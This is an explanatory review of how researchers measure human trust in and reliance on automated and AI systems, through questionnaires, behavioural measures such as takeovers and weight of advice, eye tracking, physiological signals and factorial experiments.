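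McGrath and colleagues acknowledge another explanation for the two factors. All the distrust items are negative statements, and people may answer negative statements differently whatever the subject. One could test this by adding "The system is unreliable" to the scale. If its ratings correlated more strongly with those for "The system is deceptive" than with those for "The system is reliable", the wording would be a likely cause. Content could also explain the two factors, since several distrust items concern bad intentions and several trust items concern competence. Until someone distinguishes between these explanations, researchers can report separate averages for the trust and distrust items without any disadvantage.

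### Whether different scales measure the same trust

Chancey and colleagues based their 2017 scale on theory, adapting an older questionnaire by Madsen and Gregor to the three kinds of information that Lee and See had described. Items about reliability measure trust in the machine's performance, items about how understandable it is measure trust in its process, and items about faith measure trust in its purpose.

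Rating performance, process and purpose separately can reveal changes that a single score would hide. In a 2018 flight-simulator experiment by Karpinsky and colleagues, participants tracked a target with a joystick while an alarm system with 70 per cent reliability helped them watch the engine gauges. When the tracking became more demanding, participants rated the alarm system lower on performance and process but not on purpose.

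A later reanalysis combined this experiment with three similar ones, in which 129 students at an American university had filled in both the Chancey scale and the Jian scale. The two scales were only weakly related. Jian's trust items weakly or moderately predicted all three parts of the Chancey scale, and its distrust items predicted none of them. The choice of scale could change an experiment's conclusion. In one of the four, students reported more trust on the Jian scale when they did three tasks at once than when they did two, but comparable trust on the Chancey scale. All four experiments used the same simple alarm system, so the two scales might agree better for a machine whose intentions or methods people have more reason to think about.

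Razin and Feigh are more optimistic that trust questionnaires share a common core. They collected the most cited questionnaires about trust in automation and robots, checked how well researchers had tested each one, and matched factors that research groups had named differently. They then pooled the statistical models from experiments that had used questionnaires with several factors, and concluded that the results converge on one model of how people think about trust in machines.

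Matching the names is useful in itself, because readers can otherwise mistake "competence" in one questionnaire and "ability" in another for different findings. It is less certain that the questionnaires converge on a common psychological model. Razin and Feigh began with the hypothesis that the questionnaires measure facets of such a model, and they pooled questionnaires that met standards of reliability and validity, while many experiments use untested ones. Even if one model connects all the facets, questionnaires that cover different facets can give different results, so a researcher cannot substitute the Jian scale for the Chancey scale and expect the same result.

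### The 2025 validation and the three-item form

McGrath and colleagues tested whether Jian's scale works for current AI. They recruited 270 people in the United States for each of two online studies. Each participant read about one application, such as a self-driving car or an assistant that recommends mobile phone plans, and then rated it. In the first study, half the participants read that the application had performed badly. For instance, the phone assistant had recommended a plan with poor reception and too little data, and the customer was stuck with it for six months. The second study used failures of integrity instead, such as the phone assistant listing sponsored plans first without telling the customer.

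Trust scores were much higher for the good versions in both studies, with *d* between 1.5 and 2.5. The scale therefore responds to large differences in performance and in honesty. The written stories made those differences obvious, so the studies provide less evidence about whether the scale would detect a fall in accuracy from 95 to 90 per cent.

The trust score also helped to predict whether people intended to use the application. Together with age, gender, education, general readiness to trust and the version of the story, it accounted for at least 70 per cent of the variation in intentions. This relationship may be close partly because the questions are similar. A person who has just agreed with "I can trust the system" will probably agree with "I would follow the system's recommendation" a minute later. McGrath and colleagues did not measure behaviour, which intentions predict imperfectly.

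A twelve-item questionnaire is too long for an operator in the middle of a task, so McGrath and colleagues kept only three items, which measure how confident people are in the assistant, how reliable they find it and how far they can trust it. They chose the items that correlated most strongly with the rest of the scale and with people's intentions. Familiarity was the weakest of the twelve, which is unsurprising because people can become very familiar with a machine through its repeated failures.

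In two further studies, with 182 and 180 participants, some people answered the short form and others the full scale. Both forms distinguished the good assistant from the bad one, and both predicted intentions. When performance varied, the scores were:

| | Bad assistant | Good assistant | Difference (*d*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full scale, 12 items | 3.45 | 5.05 | 1.6 |
| Short form, 3 items | 2.66 | 5.22 | 2.1 |

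A researcher who switches from the full scale to the short form halfway through a project could thus record a 0.8-point fall in trust in a bad system, even though the system has not changed. The scores probably differ because the short form has no distrust items. An assistant that recommends a poor phone plan is unreliable, but people may not think it underhanded, and their answers to the distrust items then keep its score up on the full scale.

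The short form's alpha was 0.97, above Razin and Feigh's ceiling. For three items, this implies an average correlation of about 0.92 between items, so the second and third add very little to the first. Such similar items are acceptable for tracking how trust rises and falls during a task, but they cannot be used to identify the reason for a change. Participants gave lower ratings to the assistant that hid its sponsorship, but people whose assistant had merely made a mistake could have given the same three answers.

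### Trust in machines, in a situation and in a system

Questionnaires also differ in what people rate. Some measure a person's general readiness to trust machines. McGrath and colleagues used a six-item scale by Merritt and colleagues for this, with items such as "My tendency to trust machines is high". Participants answered it before they read about any application.

Among people who read that an application had performed well, those with a greater readiness to trust machines trusted it more, with correlations between 0.41 and 0.67. Among people who read that it had performed badly, the correlations were between −0.09 and 0.15, and none was statistically significant. A person's general readiness to trust machines may matter little after a clear failure. But when the failure was one of integrity, this readiness still correlated with trust in two of the three applications. Readiness to trust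 other people was mostly unrelated to trust in the applications, so a questionnaire about trust in people is a poor substitute for one about machines.

Other instruments measure trust in a particular situation. The Situational Trust Scale for Automated Driving measures a person's trust in the car in the driving situation they have just experienced. An owner who trusts a car on a dry motorway but not on a snowy lane can report that difference, which a single rating for the car would hide.

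A third group of questionnaires measures trust in a particular system. It includes the Jian and Chancey scales and the Trust of Automated Systems Test (TOAST), which Wojton and colleagues published in 2020 for operational testing, where intended users try a system under realistic conditions. Razin and Feigh class TOAST among the instruments that focus on performance. *Measurement of Trust in Automation* lists it as one of the few recent measures whose developers explicitly linked it to an existing model of trust.

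The questionnaire should suit the decision it will inform. An airline that wants to know which trainees may be reluctant to use a new autopilot can measure their general readiness to trust automation before they start. To find out whether a software update has changed pilots' trust, the airline needs a questionnaire about that autopilot, because the update probably won't change their general readiness much.

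### When people answer

As people gain experience with a system, their trust gradually comes to depend on that experience rather than on their general readiness to trust. Their answers to the same questionnaire item can therefore have a different basis at the end of an experiment than at the start, even if the average rating has not changed.

Researchers usually hand out the Jian scale after a task or a block of trials, because answering its twelve questions during the task would interrupt the work and might influence it. A rating at the end can miss most of the changes in trust along the way. Suppose a driver's trust in an automated car is 6 until the car brakes hard for no reason, then falls to 3 and recovers to 5 by the end of the journey. Another driver's trust stays at 5 throughout an uneventful journey. Both would give the same final rating, although the first driver might have switched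 the automation off halfway.

One solution is to let people answer whenever they like. In *Anytime Trust Rating Dynamics in a Human-Robot Interaction Task* (Dekarske, Bales and colleagues, 2024), 65 people directed a robot arm that stowed cargo in a simulated space station. One of its two control programs always put the cargo in the right place, and the other put it in the wrong place half the time. Participants could move a trust slider at any moment. The timing of their ratings depended mainly on how far the robot had got with placing an item, and little on whether the placement was correct. People seem to wait until a piece of work is finished before they judge it, so a question in the middle of an action may come too early.

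The slider stayed where the participant had left it, so if nobody touched it for five minutes, their trust might have been steady or they might have been too busy to think about it. A slider is also a single item, so researchers cannot check whether a person's answers are consistent with each other. According to Dekarske and colleagues, Razin and Feigh found that 12.6 per cent of trust surveys use only one item.

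### Comparing countries and professions

If the average score is 5.0 in one country and 4.5 in another, people in the first may trust the system more, or the items may mean something different to them. A simple equation separates the two possibilities:

rating = *b* + *c* × trust + error

Here *c* is how much an item's rating changes with trust, and *b* is the item's baseline rating, which does not depend on trust. Researchers can compare average trust between two groups only if both *b* and *c* are the same in each. If only *c* is the same, they can still compare how much trust changes within each group, for example after a failure. The requirement that these values match across groups is called measurement invariance.

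A pilot and an office worker who trust their software equally can get different scores on a trust questionnaire. Suppose both mark 5 for all seven trust items and 3 for four of the five distrust items. On the remaining item, "I am wary of the system", the office worker marks 3 and the pilot marks 6, because training has taught her to be wary of every system on the aircraft, including the good ones. The office worker's score is 5.0 and the pilot's is 4.75, entirely because of what "wary" means in the pilot's job. Translation can have the same effect if the nearest word in another language is closer to "careful" or to "afraid".

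To test for this, researchers need large samples from both groups and have to fit the equation to each group separately. The validation work on Jian's scale offers limited help. The participants who supplied the scale's words were native English speakers, most or all of them at one university. McGrath and colleagues recruited only people in the United States, who read about systems they did not operate. The results therefore do not establish that train drivers and programmers understand the items in the same way.

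Questionnaires that measure how well people understand AI have the same gap. *Beyond AI Literacy* (Verí, 2026) cites a 2024 review by Lintner of 16 such scales, none of which had been tested for validity across cultures. The preprint also reports that, across three studies, the pooled correlation between people's rating of their own AI literacy and their score on a test was only 0.055. Sorting respondents by how expert they say they are may therefore not identify the actual experts, although all three studies came from one research programme and the figures in the largest do not quite add up.

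### Questions about "AI" in general

Surveys of the general population often ask about AI as a whole. *Validation of the Short General Attitudes Towards Artificial Intelligence Scale* (Schepman and Rodway, 2026) found that scores on its ten-item scale of these general attitudes predicted how comfortable people said they were with seven types of AI application. The paper also stresses that public attitudes are ambivalent, which a single question about whether people trust AI would hide.

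General attitudes toward machines are far less informative about trust in a particular system. In McGrath and colleagues' first study, one group read about a good medical diagnosis app and another read about a bad one. The two groups had almost the same general readiness to trust machines, 4.61 and 4.67 out of 7, but their trust in the app averaged 4.66 and 2.66, and their intention to use it 5.21 and 2.10.

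National averages are also hard to interpret because each respondent decides what "AI" refers to. One person may think of a chatbot that helps with homework and another of software that decides who gets a loan. If 60 per cent of people in one country say they trust AI and 40 per cent in another, the difference may reflect which systems are common there, how good they are, or how people use the word "trust". Nor can a researcher predict from either percentage whether a nurse in that country will act on an alarm that has already been wrong twice that morning.

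## Measuring reliance through behaviour and bodily signals

A nurse may give an alarm a high trust rating and still ignore it at the end of a long shift. Researchers therefore record when operators switch a machine on, when they take over from it, and how they respond to alarms or advice. These records measure reliance directly, but they also reflect how good the machine is, how hard the task is and how much else the operator has to do.

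### Time under automatic control

The simplest measure is the share of time that the machine is in control, which Muir and Moray used in their simulated plant. The figure depends on what counts as the total. Suppose a car's automated driving function works only on some roads and is available for 40 minutes of an hour's drive, and the driver uses it for 30. The share is 50 per cent of the drive but 75 per cent of the time available. On a route with fewer suitable roads, the first figure could fall even if the driver used the function whenever it was available.

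A person can also leave a machine on while continuing to check it. *How Can I Trust You?*, a study of driving, considers cars that steer, control their speed and monitor their surroundings. It describes reliance on such a car as both keeping the automation active and monitoring the driving less. A log of time under automatic control measures only the first behaviour, so a driver who reads a magazine for half an hour gets the same score as one who spends that time watching the traffic.

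### Takeovers

A takeover happens when the operator takes control from a working machine. In *Trust-Aware Assistance Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy* (Mangalindan, Rovira and Srivastava, 2024), participants supervised a simulated robot that collected objects from grocery shelves. They could let the robot try, or interrupt it and collect the object themselves with a joystick. A successful attempt by the robot earned 3 points, a failed one lost 4, and an interruption earned none.

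Under these rules, a participant scores more on average by letting the robot try if its chance of success is above 4/7, or about 57 per cent. If the penalty for failure were 10 points instead, the threshold would be about 77 per cent. A participant who thinks the robot will succeed 65 per cent of the time should let it try under the first rule and interrupt it under the second. Takeovers would rise even though the participant's trust had not changed.

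Mangalindan and colleagues modelled trust as a hidden state, either high or low, and estimated it from the participant's interruptions, the difficulty of each trial and what the robot had just done. Most participants were more likely to interrupt when their trust was low, particularly when obstacles made the object hard to reach. This result is partly circular, because the estimate of trust depends partly on the interruptions. The researchers also report that the model's estimates corresponded to participants' own ratings of trust, which is better evidence for the model.

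The robot could also request help. Researchers should count the takeovers that follow a request separately from unprompted ones, because the operator is then complying with the robot rather than overruling it.

### Responses to alarms

For an alarm, researchers can calculate compliance as the share of alarms that the operator acts on, and reliance in the narrow sense as the share of silent periods in which the operator does not intervene. They need both figures because a combined rate can hide differences between operators. Suppose one operator acts on 90 of 100 alarms and leaves 60 of 100 silent periods alone, while another acts on 60 alarms and leaves 90 silent periods alone. Both follow the system 75 per cent of the time, but the first checks for faults that the alarm might have missed in 40 silent periods, while the second ignores 40 alarms.

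The distinction between compliance and reliance matters because different errors affect each. In the doctoral dissertation *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, Patton (2023) reports that false alarms reduce compliance, while missed events reduce reliance. In a 2007 experiment by Dixon and colleagues, people whose alarm missed many events looked at the automated task more often while the alarm was silent.

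Both shares include cases in which the alarm made no difference. An operator who has already seen smoke will act when the alarm sounds, but would have acted without it. Signal detection theory, a mathematical account of how people decide from uncertain evidence, offers a way to separate the alarm's influence from that of the operator's own observations.

Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, used it in an experiment with 60 students who acted as factory inspectors. Each item appeared as a rectangle. Faulty items were taller on average, but the heights of faulty and intact items overlapped. A light turned red if an automatic classifier judged the item faulty and green if the classifier judged it intact. The students then accepted or rejected the item.

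An inspector who ignores the light rejects every rectangle above a fixed cutoff height. An inspector who uses the light needs less evidence of a fault when the light is red, so the cutoff falls, and more when it is green, so the cutoff rises. The gap between the two cutoffs measures how much the light influences the inspector. For an alarm, the two cutoffs are the one used when it sounds and the one used when it is silent.

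Researchers can work out the cutoffs from the inspector's mistakes. Suppose the heights of intact items follow a bell curve, and an inspector rejects 69 per cent of the intact items when the light is red and 7 per cent when it is green. The red-light cutoff is then 0.5 standard deviations below the average height of intact items and the green-light cutoff is 1.5 above it, so the gap is 2.0 standard deviations.

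The theory also gives the gap that would earn the most points. Let *P* be the probability that an item is faulty given the colour of the light. In this experiment a right answer was worth 2 points more than a wrong one for an intact item and 3 points more for a faulty item. Rejecting an item is worthwhile if its height is at least β times as likely among faulty items as among intact ones, where:

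β = (2/3) × (1 − *P*)/*P*

With the better of two classifiers, an item was faulty 82 per cent of the time after a red light and 9 per cent after a green one, so β is about 0.15 for red and 6.7 for green. The best gap is:

gap = (ln β for green − ln β for red) / *d*′

Here *d*′ is the distance between the average heights of faulty and intact items, in standard deviations. It shows how well the inspector can distinguish them by eye. When *d*′ is 1, the best gap is about 3.8, or 3.9 without the rounding. Douer and Meyer tested easy and hard rectangles with a good and a poor classifier:

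| Inspector's own accuracy (*d*′) | Classifier's accuracy (*d*′) | Best gap | Average observed gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| 1.0 | 2.3 | 3.9 | 2.0 |
| 2.3 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 2.3 | 2.3 | 1.7 | 1.1 |

Inspectors with hard rectangles and a good classifier had the largest gap, so the light influenced them most, but their gap also fell furthest short of the best one. Their decisions had an accuracy of 2.0 on the *d*′ scale, compared with 2.3 for the classifier alone, so they would have done better to ignore the rectangles and follow the light. Researchers who want to compare people or machines should therefore compare each observed gap with the best one.

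The gap that Douer and Meyer treat as a measure of trust more precisely measures behaviour, because an inspector who gives the light too little weight might distrust the classifier or overrate his own eyesight. The method also requires many trials with known right answers. Each student inspected 100 items with each classifier, whereas a real operator may hear only a few alarms in a month.

### Agreement with advice and switching

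Many systems recommend an answer and leave the decision to a person. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experimental studies of such AI advice. Eight used the agreement fraction, the share of final decisions that match the advice. Eight used the switch fraction, the share of decisions that people change after seeing the advice. Measuring switching requires asking people for an answer before showing them the advice, which 20 of the 22 studies did in at least one experiment.

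Agreement is a poor basis for comparing one setting with another, because two parties who are both usually right will agree even if neither listens to the other. Suppose a question has two possible answers, a machine is right with probability *p*, a person alone is right with probability *q*, and their errors are independent. They will give the same first answer with probability:

*pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)

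The table shows what happens if the person always switches in half of the disagreements:

| Machine is right | Person alone is right | First answers match | Final agreement | Decisions switched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 70% | 58% | 79% | 21% |
| 90% | 70% | 66% | 83% | 17% |
| 90% | 90% | 82% | 91% | 9% |

The machine improves in the second row, and in the third the task also becomes easier for the person. Agreement rises from 79 to 91 per cent while switching falls from 21 to 9 per cent, so a researcher would conclude that reliance had grown if they looked only at agreement, or shrunk if they looked only at switching. Dividing switches by the number of disagreements avoids this problem. The result is 50 per cent in every row, because the person responded to disagreement in the same way throughout.

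When the answer is a number, such as an estimate of a house's value, researchers can use the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final − initial) / (advice − initial)

If someone first estimates 40, receives the advice 60 and settles on 55, the weight given to the advice is (55 − 40)/(60 − 40), or 0.75, because the person has moved three-quarters of the way towards it. A weight of 0 means that the person ignored the advice, and 1 means that they adopted it completely.

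The weight of advice is undefined if the advice equals the first estimate, and unstable if the two are close. Someone who moves from 40 to 43 after receiving advice of 41 gets a weight of 3, although they may just have thought again. The average weight can also mislead, because it is 0.5 both when everyone in a group moves halfway to the advice and when half the group adopts the advice and half ignores it.

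A high weight also does not show that someone relied too much. If a person's errors are typically twice as large as the advisor's, and both sets of errors are independent and average zero, the most accurate weight for the advice is 4/(4 + 1), or 0.8. The person who gave the advice a weight of 0.75 would then have been close to the best weight. If both were equally accurate, the best weight would be 0.5, and the same person would have relied too much.

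### Whether reliance was appropriate

To distinguish good reliance from bad, researchers must consider whether the advice was right. The traditional approach counts following wrong advice as overreliance and rejecting right advice as underreliance. Raees and Papangelis found it in ten of the 22 studies they examined. Its weakness is that it uses only the advice and the final decision. If a person and a machine independently make the same mistake, this is counted as overreliance, although the advice may have had no influence.

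Schemmer and colleagues proposed two ratios in 2023 that use the first answer as well. As Raees and Papangelis describe them, relative AI reliance concerns people who start with a wrong answer and receive right advice:

relative AI reliance = wrong first answers corrected after right advice / all wrong first answers that met right advice

Relative self-reliance concerns people who start with a right answer and receive wrong advice:

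relative self-reliance = right first answers kept despite wrong advice / all right first answers that met wrong advice

Suppose a person's first answer is wrong and the advice is right in 30 cases, and the person switches to the right answer in 18 of them. Relative AI reliance is 18/30, or 0.60. In another ten cases, the person's first answer is right and the advice is wrong, and the person keeps the right answer in seven. Relative self-reliance is 7/10, or 0.70.

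The two ratios are most informative together. Someone who always follows the advice scores 1 on the first and 0 on the second, while someone who never follows it scores 0 and 1. Someone who follows 60 per cent of the advice at random scores 0.60 and 0.40. The person in the illustration followed right advice 60 per cent of the time and wrong advice 30 per cent, so they could partly tell right advice from wrong.

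The ratios leave out every case in which the first answer and the advice were both right or both wrong. They can also be based on very few cases when the machine is accurate. In the illustration, one more mistake would reduce relative self-reliance from 0.70 to 0.60. Asking for a first answer may also change what people do, because someone who has committed to an answer has had to think about the problem and may be reluctant to change it.

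Both approaches also judge reliance by outcomes, but a bad outcome does not by itself prove overreliance. Ziyang Guo and colleagues address this in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) by comparing people with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information. They distinguish two sources of loss: following the advice too often or too seldom, and failing to recognise which cases to follow it in.

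The 40 disagreements in the illustration show how such a division works. The person followed the advice 21 times, 18 times rightly and three times wrongly, and got 25 answers right. Suppose the questions were about X-ray images with two possible diagnoses, and the advice was right for all 25 sharp images but for only five of the 15 blurred ones. An ideal decision-maker who could see which images were blurred would follow the advice only on the sharp images and get 35 answers right. One who had the same information but followed the advice only 21 times, all on sharp images, would get 31 right.

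The person therefore lost four correct answers by following the advice too rarely and six by choosing the wrong occasions to follow it. A hospital might reduce the first loss by telling its doctors how accurate the machine is, and the second by warning them about blurred images. Even the ideal decision-maker was wrong five times and would score only 0.83 on relative AI reliance, so a perfect score on Schemmer and colleagues' ratios may be impossible.

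The drawback is that the researcher must specify what information was available and what each outcome was worth. This is easier in an experiment than in a hospital, where a doctor may notice something about a patient that isn't in any record.

Researchers have not settled on one of these approaches. Ten of the studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used relative AI reliance and nine used relative self-reliance. Thirteen reported overreliance and eight reported underreliance, so researchers have reported more on people who follow bad advice than on people who reject good advice. The names can also be misleading. Correcting a mistake after right advice counts as appropriate reliance in the traditional approach, but Cabitza and colleagues, who use a third approach, call it "beneficial over-reliance".

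The evidence in the review is also narrow. Twenty of the 22 studies recruited novices, and seven used a simulated AI. Most research on these measures uses questions with one right answer, where people either accept or reject the AI's answer. It is less clear how to score someone who keeps half of a chatbot's paragraph and rewrites the rest.

### How closely stated trust and behaviour are related

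Researchers often need to measure behaviour and bodily signals because trust questionnaires do not predict behaviour well. In *The relationship of trust and dependence*, Patton and Wickens (2024) reviewed studies that had recorded both self-reported trust and dependence, their term for behaviour that includes reliance and compliance. They found that the average correlation across people was quite low, so people who say they trust automation more do not necessarily depend on it more.

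Patton's dissertation of the previous year, on the same question, lists 25 correlations between questionnaire ratings and behaviour. They range from −0.23 to 0.71 and average 0.15 (the discussion gives 0.13). Differences in trust therefore accounted for about 2 per cent of the variation in behaviour.

The average is rough. The highest correlation comes from an experiment with six participants, and several others come from the same people measured in different ways. In the largest sample, of 360 people, trust correlated with compliance at 0.30 when the automation did less of the work and at 0.09 when it did more. One study reported a significant correlation with reliance but gave no figure for its non-significant correlation with compliance, so the average may be slightly too high. Even so, a researcher who measures trust with a log of button presses, or use with a questionnaire, will often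 be wrong about individuals.

Trust seems to track reliance more closely in experiments that deliberately vary a machine's reliability. Patton and Wickens found that trust ratings and dependence both increased with reliability, although the ratings increased twice as fast. A company that improves its software and then surveys its users could therefore overestimate how much more they will rely on it. The factor of two deserves some caution because ratings and rates of use have no natural common unit.

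These two findings are compatible. Suppose one operator rates her trust at 6 out of 7 and uses a machine half the time, while another rates his at 4 and uses it 80 per cent of the time. After a fault, each operator's rating falls by one point and their use of the machine falls by 10 percentage points. Each operator's reliance fell with their trust, but the more trusting operator relied on the machine less both before and after the fault.

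This may be why Lee and Moray's 1992 experiment produced negative correlations, between −0.17 and −0.23, across its 18 participants. Time-series equations of the kind they developed can still follow operators' reliance closely, but they include variables other than trust, so their success does not show how much of the change in reliance is due to trust.

### Why the relation is weak

Poor measurement is one possible reason for the low correlation across people. Random error in either measure pulls a correlation towards zero:

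observed *r* = true *r* × √(consistency of the ratings × consistency of the behaviour)

If the consistency is 0.8 for the ratings and 0.5 for the behaviour, random error would reduce a true correlation of about 0.24 to an observed correlation of 0.15. The relation would be weak even without that error. Correlations also shrink when participants differ little in trust, which is likely if they have all just used the same machine under the same conditions.

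Another explanation is that behaviour has other causes, such as self-confidence, that differ from person to person. In Patton's first experiment, participants managing a simulated warehouse used the automation more when their trust was high and their self-confidence was low.

Some influences may push trust and reliance in opposite directions. *Transparent systems, opaque results*, a study of automated aids, considers what happens when a task gets harder. People may rely on the aid more because they find the task difficult. But the aid makes more errors, and if people notice them, their trust falls. When tasks vary in difficulty, these two effects could hide a relation between trust and reliance that would be visible at any one level of difficulty.

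If workload is responsible, the relation should change when researchers vary workload. Patton found only three usable studies that varied it, and their results conflicted. In one, a higher workload went with more trust and more compliance, but reliance in the narrow sense was greatest when workload was low. In another, workload affected neither trust nor reliance. These studies do not establish that busy operators depend on machines regardless of what they think of them, though the idea is plausible.

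Chancey and Handley, in *Trust and the Compliance–Reliance Paradigm*, propose that trust links a machine's errors to the operator's behaviour only if the operator has an obvious choice and runs some risk by depending on the machine. If they are right, an experiment would underestimate the importance of trust if nothing was at stake or if people had little chance to act on their own. The relation may also depend on other features of the setting. Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues cite research by Sanders and others on combat systems, in which the relation was stronger when the autonomy was more complex and the situation was new.

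People may also rely on a source for reasons unrelated to how good they think it is. Pal, Duddu and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?*, interviewed eight computer science graduate students about getting help from teaching assistants and from AI. The students trusted the teaching assistants' knowledge but avoided asking them for fear of looking incompetent. They often used AI, despite doubting its accuracy, because it was available at any hour and nobody would judge them. One student said AI was the only option when they were stuck at two in the morning.

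The study is small, and Pal and colleagues recorded what students said about their reliance rather than observing it. Still, the mechanism it describes would not change if the AI were more accurate. A university that wanted these students to rely less on AI would probably achieve more by making it easier for them to ask a person.

These explanations can all be true at once, and a single correlation cannot separate them. Researchers would need to measure trust, self-confidence and workload repeatedly in the same people, in tasks with real consequences, and record what each person does each time.

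### Gaze

Behaviours used to measure reliance, such as takeovers, may be rare, and questionnaires interrupt the work. Eye tracking avoids both problems by continuously recording where people look. Researchers use it to measure trust because they expect operators who trust a machine to check it less.

*A Meta-Analytic Approach to Investigating the Relationship Between Human-Automation Trust and Attention* (Sato, Inman and colleagues, 2023, a conference paper hosted by NASA) combined three experiments in which automation helped with a monitoring task. People who reported more trust in the automation's performance looked at that task less often. Trust in the automation's process or purpose was not related to how often they looked. This is reasonable because a glance at the gauges shows whether the automation is working but reveals little about its methods or what it is for.

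The result needs confirmation from new data. Sato and colleagues had noticed signs of the relation in their earlier work before they analysed it formally, and the data that gave them the idea are a weak test of it.

Patton also averaged correlations between trust and monitoring. The result was −0.31, which is stronger than the average for trust and dependence, and she suggests that monitoring may be the best behavioural measure of trust. But this average comes from three correlations in two experiments, with 35 and six people. It excludes a study in which people had to act to reveal extra information. With that study included, the average was −0.14. Even a correlation of −0.31 leaves about 90 per cent of the variation in monitoring unexplained.

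Operators may also look at a machine less because they are busy. In the flight-simulator experiment by Karpinsky and colleagues, participants spent less time looking at the automated task when their workload rose, even though their trust fell. Zhang and Yang (2017) also found that people looked at the automated task less under a higher workload, while their trust did not change. A researcher using an eye tracker in a busy cockpit could therefore mistake pilots' lack of time for rising trust.

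Whether higher trust should predict more or less looking also depends on what people are looking at. In *Investigating shifts in driver attention and trust* (2025), drivers with higher trust looked at displays inside the vehicle for longer and more often. This is consistent with the idea that trusting drivers watch the road less, but a researcher who expected trusting drivers to ignore every display would interpret it as distrust. Researchers have to decide in advance which glances count as checking the machine.

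More detailed gaze measures might help assess trust. *Gaze-informed signatures of trust and collaboration in human-autonomy teams* (2025) predicted trust in artificial teammates from how people divided their gaze, how often they looked back at something and how far their eyes travelled. Such predictions could serve as a measure elsewhere only if they also worked for new people doing a different task.

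### Skin conductance and brain activity

Skin conductance is how easily a small electric current passes through the skin. It increases with sweating, so researchers use it as a sign of arousal. A driver's skin conductance might rise when the car brakes for no reason and the driver stops trusting it. It might also rise when another car cuts in, even if the driver trusts the automation as much as before.

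Heart rate is also hard to interpret, because a faster heartbeat can indicate physical effort as well as anxiety, as Hopko and Mehta (2021) point out in *Neural Correlates of Trust in Automation*. They think signals from the skin and heart probably cannot distinguish between different kinds of trust. Such signals can show when something affected the operator, but a researcher needs other evidence to identify what it was.

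Brain measures are more specific in principle. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) locates activity precisely, including deep in the brain, but it is slow and expensive and requires the person to lie in a scanner. Electroencephalography (EEG) records electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. It is fast and portable but locates activity less precisely. Functional near-infrared spectroscopy, which is also portable, uses light to measure changes in blood near the brain's surface.

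Hopko and Mehta reviewed eleven studies that manipulated trust in automation and reported where brain activity changed. Most used EEG and the others used fMRI. The locations varied widely. One EEG study found differences at 17 electrode positions, while another, about a vehicle that detected obstacles, found them at two. The review included only studies that reported a location related to the trust condition, so it would have left out studies that looked for a difference and found none.

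It is also unclear what these signals represent. In most of the studies, an algorithm gave right and wrong answers at different rates, and people's brains responded differently to the two. This difference may show that a person noticed an error, which can happen without any change in trust. An operator who knows that a machine fails one time in ten may notice the next failure and trust the machine as much as before. To separate noticing an error from a change in trust, an experiment could compare errors that participants expected with errors that changed their later ratings and behaviour.

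Many of these studies check the brain signal against a questionnaire, so any fault in the questionnaire also affects the brain measure. Hopko and Mehta also warn against applying results from one kind of technology to another, because most of the research concerns computer systems that give advice. A pattern that appears when a student sees a wrong answer on a screen may not appear in a driver whose car drifts towards the kerb. The driver's movements would also make the pattern harder to record.

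## Experiments that change the machine or the circumstances

If drivers use a parking system less in snow, it may be because the system makes more errors, because driving takes more attention, or because a scrape is more likely to turn into a skid. Outside the laboratory these factors tend to change together, but an experimenter can change one and hold the others constant. A factorial experiment tests every combination of two or more factors, which separates their effects and shows whether the effect of one depends on another.

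Wickens, Dixon and colleagues (2005), in *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, combined different alerts with different workloads. Student pilots flew a simulated drone, searched the ground for targets and watched gauges that showed the health of the drone's systems. In most groups an alert sounded when it detected a failure. Some failures came while the pilot was simply flying, and others while the pilot was inspecting a target through the camera, which was much harder work. These are the average times that pilots took to respond to a failure:

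| | Perfect alert | Alert prone to false alarms | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low workload | 2.2 s | 3.0 s | 0.8 s |
| High workload | 4.8 s | 23.3 s | 18.5 s |

The main effect of a factor is its average effect across the other conditions. Here the main effect of the worse alert is a delay of nearly ten seconds, which describes neither row. There is an interaction when the effect of one factor depends on the level of another:

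interaction = difference under high workload − difference under low workload

This comes to almost 18 seconds, so the alert's reliability mattered far more to busy pilots.

An apparent interaction can also arise because one condition is too easy. Under low workload, pilots detected every failure whichever alert they had, while under high workload, detection fell from 100 per cent with the perfect alert to 42 per cent with the worse one. A researcher could not tell from detection rates alone whether false alarms did no harm under low workload or the task was too easy to reveal it. Response times could still vary under low workload, and they show the same pattern.

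### The pasteurisation plant

Muir, Lee and Moray used a simulated plant that heats raw milk to study trust. Jieun Lee, a different Lee, rebuilt the task and describes it in *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control* (2020). A pump sends milk to a heater. Milk between 70 and 85 degrees Celsius goes to the output vat, hotter milk burns and goes to waste, and cooler milk returns to the start. The operator controls the heating by hand and can either set the pump's flow rate by typing commands or leave it to an automatic controller.

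Muir and Moray varied the pump's control and its display independently. Each could be exact, wrong by a constant amount or wrong by a varying amount, which gave nine versions of the plant. In Jieun Lee's reconstruction, the constant errors were 10 per cent. An operator who sets the flow to 100 sees 110 on the screen if the pump runs too fast and the display is accurate, or if the pump is exact and the display reads too high. The two faults affect the milk differently, so the design can separate trust in what the pump does from trust in what its display shows.

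In *Trust in automation. Part II. Experimental studies of trust and human intervention*, Muir and Moray report that any sign of incompetence in the automation reduced operators' trust, even when it had no effect on the plant's overall performance. Trust correlated highly with use, and operators rejected the automation they distrusted. The average correlation across the studies Patton collected was only 0.15. One likely reason for the difference is that the plant's operators could switch to manual control whenever they wanted.

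In a 1992 experiment, Lee and Moray tracked operators' trust during a persistent fault. According to Jieun Lee, trust was lowest when the fault first appeared and then partly recovered, without returning to its earlier level. Lee and Moray's time-series equation can reproduce this pattern if φ₃, the weight of the previous trial's fault, is negative. Suppose φ₁ is 0.7, φ₃ is −0.9, performance stays constant and the fault first lowers trust by 2 points. Trust is then 1.6 points below its starting level on the next trial and 1.3 below on the one after, and it eventually settles about 0.7 below. Trust may have recovered because the operators learned what the fault did and how to work around it.

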